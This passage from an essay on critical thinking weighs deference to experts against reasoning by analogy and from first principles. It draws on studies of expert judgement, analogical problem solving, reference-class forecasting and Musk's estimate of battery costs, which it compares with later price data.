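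Training in biases and fallacies therefore still has a role in his scheme, but a smaller one than it seems. Informal fallacies are faults of content or use, so spotting one usually takes some knowledge of the subject. Judging whether a biologist's comparison between mice and people is a bad analogy requires knowing how alike the two are in the relevant way, and the biologist knows more about that than a layperson does.

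### How research can make people less well informed

Some people who reject expert opinion have thought about the subject a great deal. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, mentions that online groups opposed to pandemic measures such as masks encouraged members to analyse the raw figures themselves and even ran tutorials on how to do it. He thinks doing their own research helps lead such people to their views, so it is no accident that they value it.

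Levy describes two ways laypeople can lose knowledge by studying an expert topic. They may come to believe something false, because they can't tell good evidence from evidence that only looks good. Or they may keep a true belief but lose their justification for it, because they have met dozens of objections they can't answer. Even experts run these risks outside their own field, and fields are narrow. An expert on farming and markets in Renaissance Italy may be unable to judge a claim about the intellectual life of its cities.

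He still approves of "shallow research", which means consulting reliable sources written for non-experts to decide whom to believe. Someone who comes across the Holocaust denier David Irving can read the Wikipedia article on him and a popular book by the historian Richard Evans, without needing to search the German archives.

People who want to understand a subject can study it in more depth, provided they don't expect to test the experts. Levy compares them to a pupil who does a classroom experiment on Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. If her results don't fit the law, she concludes that she has made a mistake, and she may still learn something about springs. This is close to Matheson's position, but Levy thinks Matheson underestimates the risk that people will be persuaded by what they read. Levy advises them to expect convincing evidence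 against the experts that they can't answer, and to give it little weight. They should begin to wonder whether the experts are wrong only after failing many times, in varied ways, to confirm what the experts say, and then they should consult other people first.

Levy admits his advice has drawbacks. Laypeople have occasionally exposed real conspiracies, and AIDS activists who learned the language of virology made medical research more inclusive. His advice also depends on a society's institutions picking out the right experts. Soviet institutions promoted Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity for political reasons, with disastrous results for farming. Levy thinks laypeople cannot independently check for such failures, but would seldom do better by relying on themselves.

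### Objections to deference

Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies to Huemer that trusting experts is reasonable only if one has thought critically about whom to trust. Anyone who follows Huemer's advice responsibly is therefore already a critical thinker. This is true in the ordinary sense of "critical thinker", but Huemer's definition concerns the evidence on the issue itself. A woman who checks her surgeon's record carefully and then takes his word about the operation, without weighing his reasons, has thought critically only in the ordinary sense. Ritola's reply is a reason to learn how to choose experts, but not to overrule them.

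Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects to the comparison with medicine. A patient can usually tell whether a treatment has worked, but disputes over abortion or gun control depend partly on values, and nobody can check a moral expert's answers in the same way, if there are moral experts at all. Vaidya cites a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that professional philosophers' judgements about moral cases shifted substantially with the order in which they read the cases.

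Vaidya argues that if there are no experts on values, Huemer's argument doesn't apply to disputes about values. If there are such experts, they are mostly divided, and Huemer would have everyone else suspend judgement on many questions about what matters. Vaidya thinks people can't do this without losing part of who they are. He argues that everyone needs a *critical identity*, a standpoint for evaluating things that includes the values one has chosen to care about. He adds that a democracy seeks its citizens' assent to its policies, which requires citizens to understand the reasons for those policies and accept them on that basis.

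This is a good reply on questions of value, and Huemer's examples do include abortion. But it doesn't address the factual parts of the same disputes, such as whether gun laws reduce accidental deaths. A strong critical identity might even do harm on factual questions if it led people to accept whichever figures suited their values. Vaidya accepts that Huemer is right in a limited set of cases.

The economist David Friedman argues that a typical expert knows about only one part of a controversy. A climate scientist can predict temperatures better than Friedman can, but estimating the cost of a warmer climate requires economics, which Friedman knows and the climate scientist probably doesn't. He thinks people can often judge the arguers without knowing their subject. If someone cites the higher murder rates of American states with the death penalty as proof that it doesn't deter murder, a careful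 reader can ask whether those states kept the penalty because they had more murders. A writer who ignores this possibility is either dishonest or not very competent. Friedman also warns that if everyone simply trusts experts, partisans have a strong incentive to control who counts as one.

Huemer replied that he and Friedman hardly disagreed. He thought it was better for Friedman to think issues through for himself, but that very few people are like Friedman and most "will mess it up". To show that credentials prove little, Friedman had said that the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman reversed his view of minimum wages after becoming a public intellectual. Huemer observed that Friedman had appealed to what most economists thought and given a reason to suspect one of them of bias, without arguing the economics itself. This is close to Huemer's own advice.

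The exception for very able people is hard to use, however, because people who overrate their own judgement are the most likely to think it applies to them.

Deference can also go too far. *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (Simpson and Handfield, 2025) criticises a stronger view in Levy's book *Bad Beliefs*. Levy argues that people are rational to defer almost without question to the authorities their own community recognises, even when this leads them to believe that the earth is a few thousand years old. He reasons that human knowledge accumulates because people copy one another, often without knowing why a practice works.

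Simpson and Handfield answer that copying only one's own group can block knowledge as well as spread it. They take up Levy's own example of nineteenth-century explorers who dismissed potentially life-saving dietary advice from indigenous people. The explorers relied on others all the time, for instance in navigation, but only on people in their own group. Simpson and Handfield also imagine a member of a doomsday cult whose leader moves the date of the apocalypse after the world fails to end. The follower can't check the leader's astronomy, but she can see that his story is inconsistent, and she would be right to stop believing him.

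Advocates of relying on experts favour improving the information that reaches people over trying to improve people's reasoning, because they expect it to do more good. But somebody has to work out which sources are reliable, and people can't do that by deferring to the authorities they already trust. A community therefore needs some members who question those authorities and many who don't, in a proportion that depends on what everyone else is doing.

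### How reliable experts are

The expert's 80% accuracy so far is an assumption taken from Huemer's example, where the better instrument is right 80% of the time. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, thinks real experts are much less accurate. According to him, research shows that they do little better than chance and much worse than decision procedures, such as fixed rules for combining evidence. He asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time.

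Levy relies on studies including the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which Levy summarises as showing that supposed experts' political and economic predictions were no more reliable than non-experts'. Levy also mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes's finding that patients of psychiatrists and psychologists did no better than patients of counsellors with minimal training.

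Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, replies that being an expert is different from having a reputation as one, so we should conclude that someone who does no better than a coin toss isn't an expert. Seidel acknowledges that this reply could protect experts from any evidence against them, and Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, makes the same complaint. The reply also gives novices little help. As Worsnip points out, the advice to trust experts is easy to follow but sometimes bad if "expert" means someone with the status of one, and good but hard to follow if it means someone who is actually reliable.

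The philosopher David Botting raised a better objection, that experts who do no better than novices may still do better than chance. Mizrahi answered that novices are only guessing, so they are right 50% of the time, and experts who match them must be too. But novices don't guess. They know enough to do much better than chance on some questions, and they do much worse on others, such as the Monty Hall puzzle, where only about 15% of people make the right choice. A bias pushes errors in one direction, so it can take people below chance. The finding that experts match novices therefore doesn't show how often either group is right.

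Mizrahi's evidence also includes a good deal of forecasting, which is only part of what experts do. Predicting an election is a very different task from saying whether a virus causes AIDS. *Mizrahi and Seidel*, a paper on their exchange, concludes that the evidence shows expert predictions are unreliable, but that this is no reason to distrust expert opinion in general.

Even if Mizrahi were right about every field, his argument wouldn't be a reason to think for oneself. On his figures the expert is right perhaps 55% of the time and the novice 50%, so the novice should still follow the expert or, better, a decision procedure. And if 101 experts were each right only 55% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 84% of the time.

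How far to trust experts probably depends on the field. Levy discusses the suggestion that people should defer mainly in fields where experts get fast and reliable feedback on their judgements. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while someone who predicts the fall of a government may wait ten years for an outcome that is then disputed. Levy thinks ordinary people can easily learn which fields have a poor record, but that even in those fields they would probably do no worse by deferring to experts than by trusting themselves.

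## The case for reasoning by analogy from known examples

On the third view of good judgement, a weather forecaster is good mostly because they have built up thousands of past cases to draw on. The educational psychologist John Sweller told EducationHQ, an education news site, that if you can think critically about something, "it's because you have a lot of knowledge about it". He said there was no evidence that any teaching method could produce critical thinking as such. The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham has likewise argued that critical thinking depends on what people know about the subject, so they can't learn it once and then use it on anything.

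When novice students sort physics problems into groups, they put together the ones with blocks on a slope, according to the SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development. Expert physicists group problems by the principle that solves them, such as the work–energy theorem. Telling the students to look beyond surface features wouldn't help, because they haven't learned the physics they need to recognize the shared principle.

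In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting crews make decisions. Klein later described the research in an article with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of intuition (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). The researchers had expected a commander to compare two options, but most considered only one. A commander recognised the kind of fire he was facing, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he adjusted the plan, and he moved on to another only if he couldn't fix the first.

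Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but researchers took them through particular incidents and identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a nurse who knew only adult patients could have been misled by her experience.

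These studies are better evidence of how good professionals think than of how often they are right, because researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. Kahneman had a very different early experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel that way.

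Knowing a subject isn't always enough, either. In their first joint study, Kahneman and Tversky asked expert statisticians, two of whom had written textbooks, how many participants a psychology experiment should have. The experts followed their intuitions and chose badly, although they knew the rules for calculating it. This is a problem for Sweller, since the statisticians had plenty of knowledge, and for anyone who expects people to avoid an error once they have learned the rule against it.

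### When to trust experienced judgement

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but after several years of discussion they agreed on two conditions for trusting a practised intuition. First, the situation must contain reliable cues, which are observable signs with a stable connection to what happens next. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Share prices fail the first condition, because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict them, and the prices would have changed.

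The first condition also explains why Tetlock's political experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-range forecasting. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible, so on their account we can infer little from the failure about how well the experts understand current politics.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and the new cases seemed to confirm his hunches.

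The conditions apply to tasks, not whole professions. An auditor may be very good at judging whether customers will pay what they owe and much worse at noticing fraud. In a review, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. He placed nurses, doctors and auditors in both groups.

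People can't tell which of their intuitions are skilled by how confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often comes from how well the information fits together, even if the information is poor. It is safer to judge an intuition by how predictable the task is and how much feedback the person has had. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers agree that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

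### How an analogy works

A fire commander can recognise a pattern from hundreds of cases, but most people facing a new problem have only one or two, and have to work out what those have in common with it. The leading account of how they do this is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, from *Structure-Mapping* (1983). According to the theory, an analogy matches the relations between things, even if the things themselves are not alike. Gentner's recent summary, *Analogy* (2025), divides the process into retrieving a known case from memory, mapping it onto the new one (which includes carrying inferences across), and evaluating the result.

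The best-known experiments on analogy use a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, while a weak ray would harm neither. Participants have to work out how the doctors could use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue.

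Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story to go with Duncker's radiation problem. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he divides his men into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they all arrive together.

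| Fortress story | Tumour problem |
|---|---|
| The general wants to capture the fortress | The doctor wants to destroy the tumour |
| The whole army can't use one road | A strong ray can't follow one path |
| One small group is too weak | One weak ray is too weak |
| Small groups attack from many roads at once | *Weak rays converge from many directions at once* |

Someone who remembers the story can align the first three rows and infer the last entry, which is the solution. The fortress corresponds to the tumour because each is the target of a force that can't be sent at full strength along one path. The match is imperfect because the mines threaten the army itself, while the rays threaten the tissue they pass through. The inference still needs checking. It works here because weak rays add up where they meet, but it would fail if the doctor had only one source of rays and no way to aim them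 from several sides at once.

Gick and Holyoak also wrote a version in which the general has to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. The fortress and roads are the same, and the general divides his army in the same way, but now he does it so that people all over the country can see the soldiers. On the surface, this story closely resembles the first one and looks nothing like the tumour problem. Only the attack story shares the tumour problem's structure, in which a force has to overcome a target without doing damage on the way. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) count a feature as structural if it affects how the goal can be reached and as surface if it doesn't.

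### Why people overlook cases they know

In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave students the attack story, the parade story or no story, and told those with a story that it might help with the tumour problem. In another, students memorised three stories, supposedly for a test of recall, with the attack story in the middle. The researchers then told only some of them that one of the stories might help with the problem. The table gives the share of students who found the converging rays, including those who found only part of the solution.

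| What the students had | Found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| Parade story, with hint | 49% |
| Attack story, with hint | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, with hint | 92% |
| Three memorised stories, without hint | 20% |
| Attack story alone, memorised, without hint | 41% |

The drop from 92% to 20% is the most important result. The hint didn't say which story to use or how to use it. Both groups remembered the attack story about equally well, recalling roughly 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. So the students without the hint presumably had the knowledge they needed, but most of them never thought to use it. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of the 15 had really used the story.

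That experiment had only 27 students, so its exact percentages mean little, but later studies have found the same pattern. According to Holyoak and Koh, in a typical experiment of this kind about 75% of people solve the problem with a hint, 30% before the hint and 10% without a story. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the 1980 experiment and also found that the hint made a significant difference. Comparing success with and without a hint has become a standard way to study how people retrieve past cases, according to Novick and Holyoak (1991).

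Memorising a story about a fortress and then being given a problem about a tumour is arguably unlike ordinary life. Gentner describes a study by Trench and Minervino that instead used popular films people had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue for something in a situation that had the same structure as a scene in the film. When the situation also resembled the scene on the surface, 70% used the film in their argument, compared with only 30% when it didn't.

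People do much better when the known case looks like the new one. Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook had explained the tumour problem a few days earlier. The new problem was to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb without breaking the glass, using a laser, which is much more like an X-ray than an army is. With no hint, 81% of them thought of converging lasers, compared with 10% of students on the same course who had used other textbooks.

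Relying on surface likeness is often sensible, because things that look alike often work alike. But it can bring the wrong case to mind. Holyoak and Koh cite an experiment by Thomas Gilovich in which people recommended responses to an imaginary political crisis. Superficial resemblances to real historical events influenced what they recommended.

A remembered case can also stop people from looking further. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, students given the attack story proposed an average of 1.2 solutions besides the converging rays, compared with 2.1 for students given no story. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who sent small groups down the same road one after another, ten went on to suggest spreading the radiation out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Musk's complaint that analogy is copying with minor variations applies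 to those ten, whose solution fails because it would damage healthy tissue as much as the tumour.

Gentner reports that people get better at retrieving cases by their structure as they gain expertise in a subject. This supports Sweller, but it also means that novices, who most need a good analogy, are the least likely to think of one.

### What comparing cases adds

Teachers can help people notice relevant cases. In 1983, Gick and Holyoak had some students read two stories with converging solutions, one about the general's attack and one about firefighters who put out a blaze from all sides, and write down how the two were alike. These students were more likely to solve the tumour problem, both before and after the hint, than students who had read only one such story and an unrelated one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) add that students who described the likeness better were more likely to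 succeed, though abler students might simply have done better at both tasks. Comparing the stories probably brought out the general idea of weak forces meeting at a target, which students could then recall for a problem that didn't involve armies or fires.

Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that novices learning to negotiate did markedly better when they compared two cases than when they studied the same cases separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) called comparison the best-established way of getting people to apply what they have learned to problems with the same structure.

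The average benefit of comparing cases is fairly large. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 336 tests from 57 experiments and found an effect size of 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.56. An effect of that size would put about 69% of those who compared cases above the average of the others. However, some of the others had studied the cases one at a time, while the rest had ordinary lessons. Comparison worked better when teachers asked for similarities and explained the principle afterwards. The effects were larger on immediate tests than on later ones, which suggests that some of the benefit fades.

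People learn one principle at a time this way. The students who compared the general with the firefighters got better at problems about converging forces, and there is no reason to think they reasoned better about anything else. But a bias also has a structure that recurs in very different settings. A teacher could ask pupils to compare a company that keeps funding a failing factory with someone who sits through a dreadful film because the ticket was expensive. If that helped them recognise the sunk cost fallacy in a third setting, the method would be useful for bias training as well as for teaching school subjects.

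### How to test an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows why we can't judge an analogy's strength by counting similarities, although textbooks often say that more similarities make an analogy stronger. For example, being the same colour, as a relation between swans, follows the same logical rules as being the same length, as a relation between lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

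Gentner's theory favours analogies that match whole systems of connected relations, but according to the encyclopedia, this preference can mislead too. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so one might infer that simple life may exist on Mars. Mars today is very cold, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the ancient planet was probably the better place for life. Cold makes life harder, so this similarity counts against the conclusion.

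In *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Bartha (2009) proposes two tests for a good analogical argument. First, the known case must have a clear connection between the features it shares with the new case and the further feature that the argument infers. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two.

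A strong example from the encyclopedia is geometrical. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. The connection in the known case is a proof. For a rectangle with sides *x* and *y*:

area = *xy* = [(*x* + *y*) ÷ 2]² − [(*x* − *y*) ÷ 2]²

A fixed perimeter fixes *x* + *y*, so the area is largest when the sides are equal. The proof depends on the fact that two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. To apply the second test, one asks whether boxes have anything similar. A box with sides *x*, *y* and *z* has three different faces, with areas *xy*, *yz* and *zx*. A fixed surface area fixes their sum, and their product is the square of the volume:

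(*xy*)(*yz*)(*zx*) = (*xyz*)²

The rule about products also holds for three positive numbers, so the volume is largest when the faces are equal, which makes the box a cube. The analogy passes both tests, and in this case working through it also proves the conclusion.

A much weaker argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. He observed that the other planets orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had living creatures too. His argument does badly on the first test. Sunlight has an obvious connection with life, but the moon gets sunlight too and is lifeless, and Reid gave no reason to think that sunlight and the other similarities were together enough for life. It also does badly on the second test, because Reid knew too little about conditions on the planets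 to rule out a critical difference, such as a lack of liquid water.

Even a good analogy usually gives only a reason to investigate further. In 1934, a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures, so he guessed that meperidine might relieve pain too. Tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book, Easwaran observes that people typically argue by analogy in areas they don't yet understand well enough for stronger kinds of argument.

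Anyone can learn Bartha's tests, but applying them takes knowledge of the subject. A person who has never seen the proof about rectangles can't say which features of rectangles matter. The tests still give a novice good questions to ask an expert.

### Reference classes

One past case may be a fluke, so using many is safer. Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo called this taking the *outside view* of a plan. The planner asks how long similar projects took instead of working out how long each step should take. The group of similar past cases is called a *reference class*. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the idea into a procedure for forecasting their costs.

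Kahneman learned the need for it from his own mistake. In the 1970s, he joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on judgement and decision-making. The team members' estimates of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After they gave their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Yet his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. Like the students who had memorised the fortress story, he knew the relevant cases but hadn't thought of them.

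Suppose a city expects a new tram line to cost £500 million. It finds ten finished lines elsewhere, which went over budget by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 45, 60, 80 and 110%. The average is 40%, so the city should expect to pay about £700 million. If it wants a margin that would have covered eight of the ten, it should add 60% and budget £800 million. Nobody has to work out what will go wrong, because the past figures already include the cost of strikes, bad weather and unexpected pipes under the road.

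This is reasoning by analogy, with the examples retrieved deliberately and the result given as a range. Statistics from past cases can also be more accurate than an expert's impression of the current one. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or fixed procedure. The formula did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the formula's advantage to consistency. A formula uses weak cues the same way every time, whereas people give different answers to the same case on different days.

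The main objection is that the forecast depends on which class of past projects is used. Suppose that four of the ten tram lines ran on old railway tracks, as the new one will, and that they went over budget by 0, 5, 10 and 45%. Their average is 15%, which brings the forecast down to £575 million. The smaller class is more like the new project, but with only four cases, a single one can change the average a lot. If the worst of them had gone over by 110% instead of 45%, the average would have been about 31%. No formula determines which class is right, and someone who wants the line built will be tempted to choose the one that gives the lower forecast.

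Bartha's tests help a little. The planner can ask why old tracks should keep costs down, and whether that reason applies in this city. Choosing the reference class before looking at the figures also helps, as does trying more than one. If the city would build the line even at £700 million, it doesn't have to settle which class is right.

A reference class is also reliable only if the future resembles the past. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about formulas, which need a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. If someone invents a much cheaper way to lay track, a forecast based on the ten old lines will be too high. In Musk's rocket example, decades of past prices were an excellent guide to the cost of the next rocket if companies kept building them the same way, but not to how cheaply someone might build one differently.

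## Whether first-principles reasoning can do without analogy and authority

Musk recommends first-principles reasoning for cases like the rocket. The popular claim would be much stronger if people could reason this way without relying on past examples or experts. Musk's battery example is a good one to check because he gave figures and enough time has passed to compare them with what happened.

### The method in steps

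First-principles reasoning has no standard procedure, but Musk's examples and Wait But Why's account of his thinking suggest five steps. Suppose someone wants a cheaper battery for electric cars.

1. State the goal, for instance a battery cheap enough for the car to compete with a petrol one.
2. List the constraints. The battery has to store enough energy and survive a crash, suppliers charge a certain price, and factories make batteries in a certain way.
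3. Separate the constraints that nature fixes from those that people fix. Chemistry limits how much energy a kilogram of a given material can store, but no law of nature sets a supplier's price.
4. Work out what is possible if only the natural constraints hold.
5. Test the answer by trying to build the battery, and revise whatever turns out to be wrong.

The third step is harder than it looks, because many constraints don't belong clearly on either side. The price of nickel depends partly on how much is in the ground and partly on how much other buyers want. People write crash-safety rules, but a car maker can't ignore them.

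Wait But Why stresses the last step. It argues that in science every premise holds only "for now", and that a plan is a hypothesis one tests by acting on it. According to Farnam Street, Musk also tells people to ask for negative feedback, "particularly from friends". In her interview with him, Levine quoted his advice that innovators should study physics. So even Musk expects people to learn an established subject first and to let others criticise the result.

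### The battery calculation

In a 2012 interview with the internet entrepreneur Kevin Rose, Musk imagined someone who says that battery packs will always be expensive because they always have been. He put their historical price at $600 per kilowatt-hour, as quoted in *Some Interesting Links* (goodwine, 2013). At that price, a 60 kilowatt-hour car battery would cost $36,000.

Musk then asked what a battery contains. In a transcript of the clip, he lists cobalt, nickel, aluminium, carbon, some polymers and a steel can, and says these would cost about $80 per kilowatt-hour on the London Metal Exchange. The materials therefore made up only about 13% of the price, and he concluded that batteries could be "much, much cheaper than anyone realizes".

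The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed battery prices every year since 2010. The table compares Musk's figures with the results of the firm's last four surveys, as reported in Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) and Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). A pack consists of many cells, which store the energy, plus their housing and electronics.

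| | Dollars per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Musk's historical pack price | 600 |
| Musk's estimate for materials | 80 |
| Average pack, 2023 | 139 |
| Average pack, 2024 | 115 |
| Average pack, 2025 | 108 |
| Average pack, 2026 | 117 |
| Average electric-car pack, 2026 | 104 |
| Average electric-car cell, 2026 | 78 |

Musk was right that batteries could become much cheaper. The pack that would have cost $36,000 now costs about $6,200. About 93% of the gap between his two figures has closed, and the fall is larger after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2012, so $80 then is worth about $112 now, close to the price of an average finished pack.

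But the fall took a long time, and his calculation couldn't predict how long. Packs for stationary storage, such as the batteries that back up a power grid, averaged $70 in 2025, according to ESS News' *BNEF*. That was thirteen years after the interview, and the first time their average had dropped below $80. In 2026 it rose to $89. A company that expected the whole fall within three years could have gone bankrupt even though it was right that prices would fall that far.

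Musk also left out everything except materials. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's fall to spare factory capacity, fierce competition and a shift to cheaper lithium iron phosphate cells. Packs became cheaper even though metal prices rose. In 2026, the average pack cost $88 per kilowatt-hour in China and $145 in North America, largely because of tariffs and the cost of producing locally, which a list of materials doesn't include. BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou told Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, that such policies typically don't change the trend over five or ten years. If so, it was reasonable to ignore them in a long-range estimate, but it would be a mistake to do so when budgeting for next year.

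The average electric-car cell now costs $78, including the factory's costs and before adjusting for inflation, so the $80 was not a lower limit. One reason is that manufacturers have changed the materials. Iron phosphate cells, which contain no nickel or cobalt, average $58. According to The Information, Musk later said he expected them to make up two-thirds of Tesla's car batteries. His calculation was about one kind of battery at one set of metal prices, so the answer changed when manufacturers changed the battery, and by luck it changed in the direction he had predicted.

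It is less clear that Musk beat reasoning by analogy, because the person he argued against was using it badly. BloombergNEF's average battery price has risen in only two years since 2010 (2022 and 2026), so prices were already falling when Musk spoke. Solar panels had also become far cheaper as factories made more of them. Someone who used other mass-produced technologies as a reference class would have expected batteries to get cheaper too, and would have had some idea of how fast.

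Still, many people with experience of the industry underestimated how far battery prices would fall. Fortune (2015) reported that Tesla's technology chief, J. B. Straubel, had long predicted much steeper falls than most executives in the electronics, car and energy industries did. This is some evidence for Tesla's way of thinking. But people tell the battery story because it ended well, and nobody has counted the entrepreneurs who added up the price of the materials, concluded that a product could be cheap, and failed to make it cheaply.

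### Where the premises came from

The next table lists what Musk's conclusion depended on and where someone making the same argument would most likely have got it.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Packs have cost about $600 per kilowatt-hour | Authority: suppliers and market reports, though Tesla could observe its own bills |
| Batteries contain nickel, cobalt, aluminium and so on | Observation for a chemist who takes one apart, authority for most other people |
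| How much of each material a kilowatt-hour needs | Authority: chemists and engineers |
| What each metal costs | Authority: the exchange's published prices |
| The materials cost about $80 in total | Derived from the two lines above |
| Metals will cost about the same when factories need far more of them | Analogy with past prices |
| Better manufacturing can remove most of the other $520 | Analogy with other products that became cheaper |

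Only one of the seven is derived, and it is a piece of arithmetic that a child could do.

The last line matters most, and Musk supported it only with the word "clearly". Cheap materials show that a product *might* become cheap, but not that anybody can make it cheaply. The silicon in a computer chip costs very little, but an advanced chip is still expensive because the factory costs billions. To judge that batteries were different, Musk needed to know something about how factories make batteries and how other manufacturing costs had fallen, and so he relied on the knowledge of past cases that he was supposed to be doing without.

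None of this makes the argument bad. Musk took the price of nickel on trust, but anyone can look it up, and customers would soon complain if an exchange published wrong prices. Instead of trusting the industry's doubtful forecast, which would have been much harder to check, he trusted several safer claims. This seems to be the main advantage of the method. Someone reasoning from first principles can judge the conclusion independently, but almost always has to rely on authorities for the premises.

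### How derivations go wrong

A derivation is no better than its premises. Wait But Why describes how the English theologian Thomas Burnet tried to explain the earth's landscape in 1681. He assumed that the earth had formed about 6,000 years earlier as a perfect sphere with water inside. In his account, the surface dried and cracked, the water burst out in the biblical flood, and the damage left mountains and valleys.

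Burnet fits the definition of a first-principles thinker quite well, because he took certain statements as basic and reasoned from them to a conclusion, although the essay presents him as the opposite. His premises were wrong. Geologists found this out by examining rocks, which from 1907 they could date by measuring how far their radioactive elements had decayed, rather than by reasoning more strictly from what Burnet believed. A defender of Wait But Why could reply that a true first-principles thinker would have given up the premises when the evidence changed. That is fair, but then testing is what protects people from error, and they can test conclusions reached by analogy just as well.

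A *hidden constraint* is one that the reasoner never put on the list. In the sofa example, a buyer measures the frame and the front door and correctly concludes that the sofa will go through. The delivery crew gets it through the door but can't turn it in the narrow hall. The buyer could have learned this from neighbours with an identical hall who had tried a similar sofa, even if none of them had ever thought about the hall. The outcomes of past cases reflect even constraints that nobody has noticed, like the pipes under the tram lines. This is a good reason to look at how others have done something before deciding that the usual way is mere custom.

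Errors also build up along a chain of reasoning. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each 95% likely to be right, and a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. The chance that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each step in a ten-step argument independently has a 95% chance of being right, every step looks safe, but the argument has a 40% chance of containing a mistake. With twenty steps, that chance rises to 64%. To be 95% sure of a whole ten-step argument, one would have to be about 99.5% sure of each step. If a step is wrong, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it.

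Testing each step helps a lot. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, and the reasoner checks every step and corrects four out of five mistakes. Each step is then right 99% of the time, and the chance that all ten are right rises from 60% to 90%. A reasoner who tests only at the end can learn that something is wrong, but not which step caused it.

Musk's battery argument was short and had a wide margin for error. If the materials had cost twice his estimate, they would have come to $160, still only about a quarter of $600. Many arguments from first principles have neither advantage. Deriving the best way to run a school from the nature of learning takes many more steps, and small mistakes could reverse the conclusion.

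### Descartes on mind and body

Descartes tried to prevent such errors by starting from a premise that nobody could doubt. In the *Discourse*, he went on from "I think, therefore I am" to ask what he was. He could pretend that he had no body, but not that he didn't exist. He concluded that he was a substance whose whole nature was to think and which didn't depend on anything material. The view that mind and body are different kinds of thing is called *dualism*.

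In 1641, the theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes's ability to doubt that he had a body doesn't show that he could exist without one. Someone can be certain that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, that the square on its longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two sides, even though the theorem is true of that triangle. What people can doubt about a thing depends on how much they know about it.

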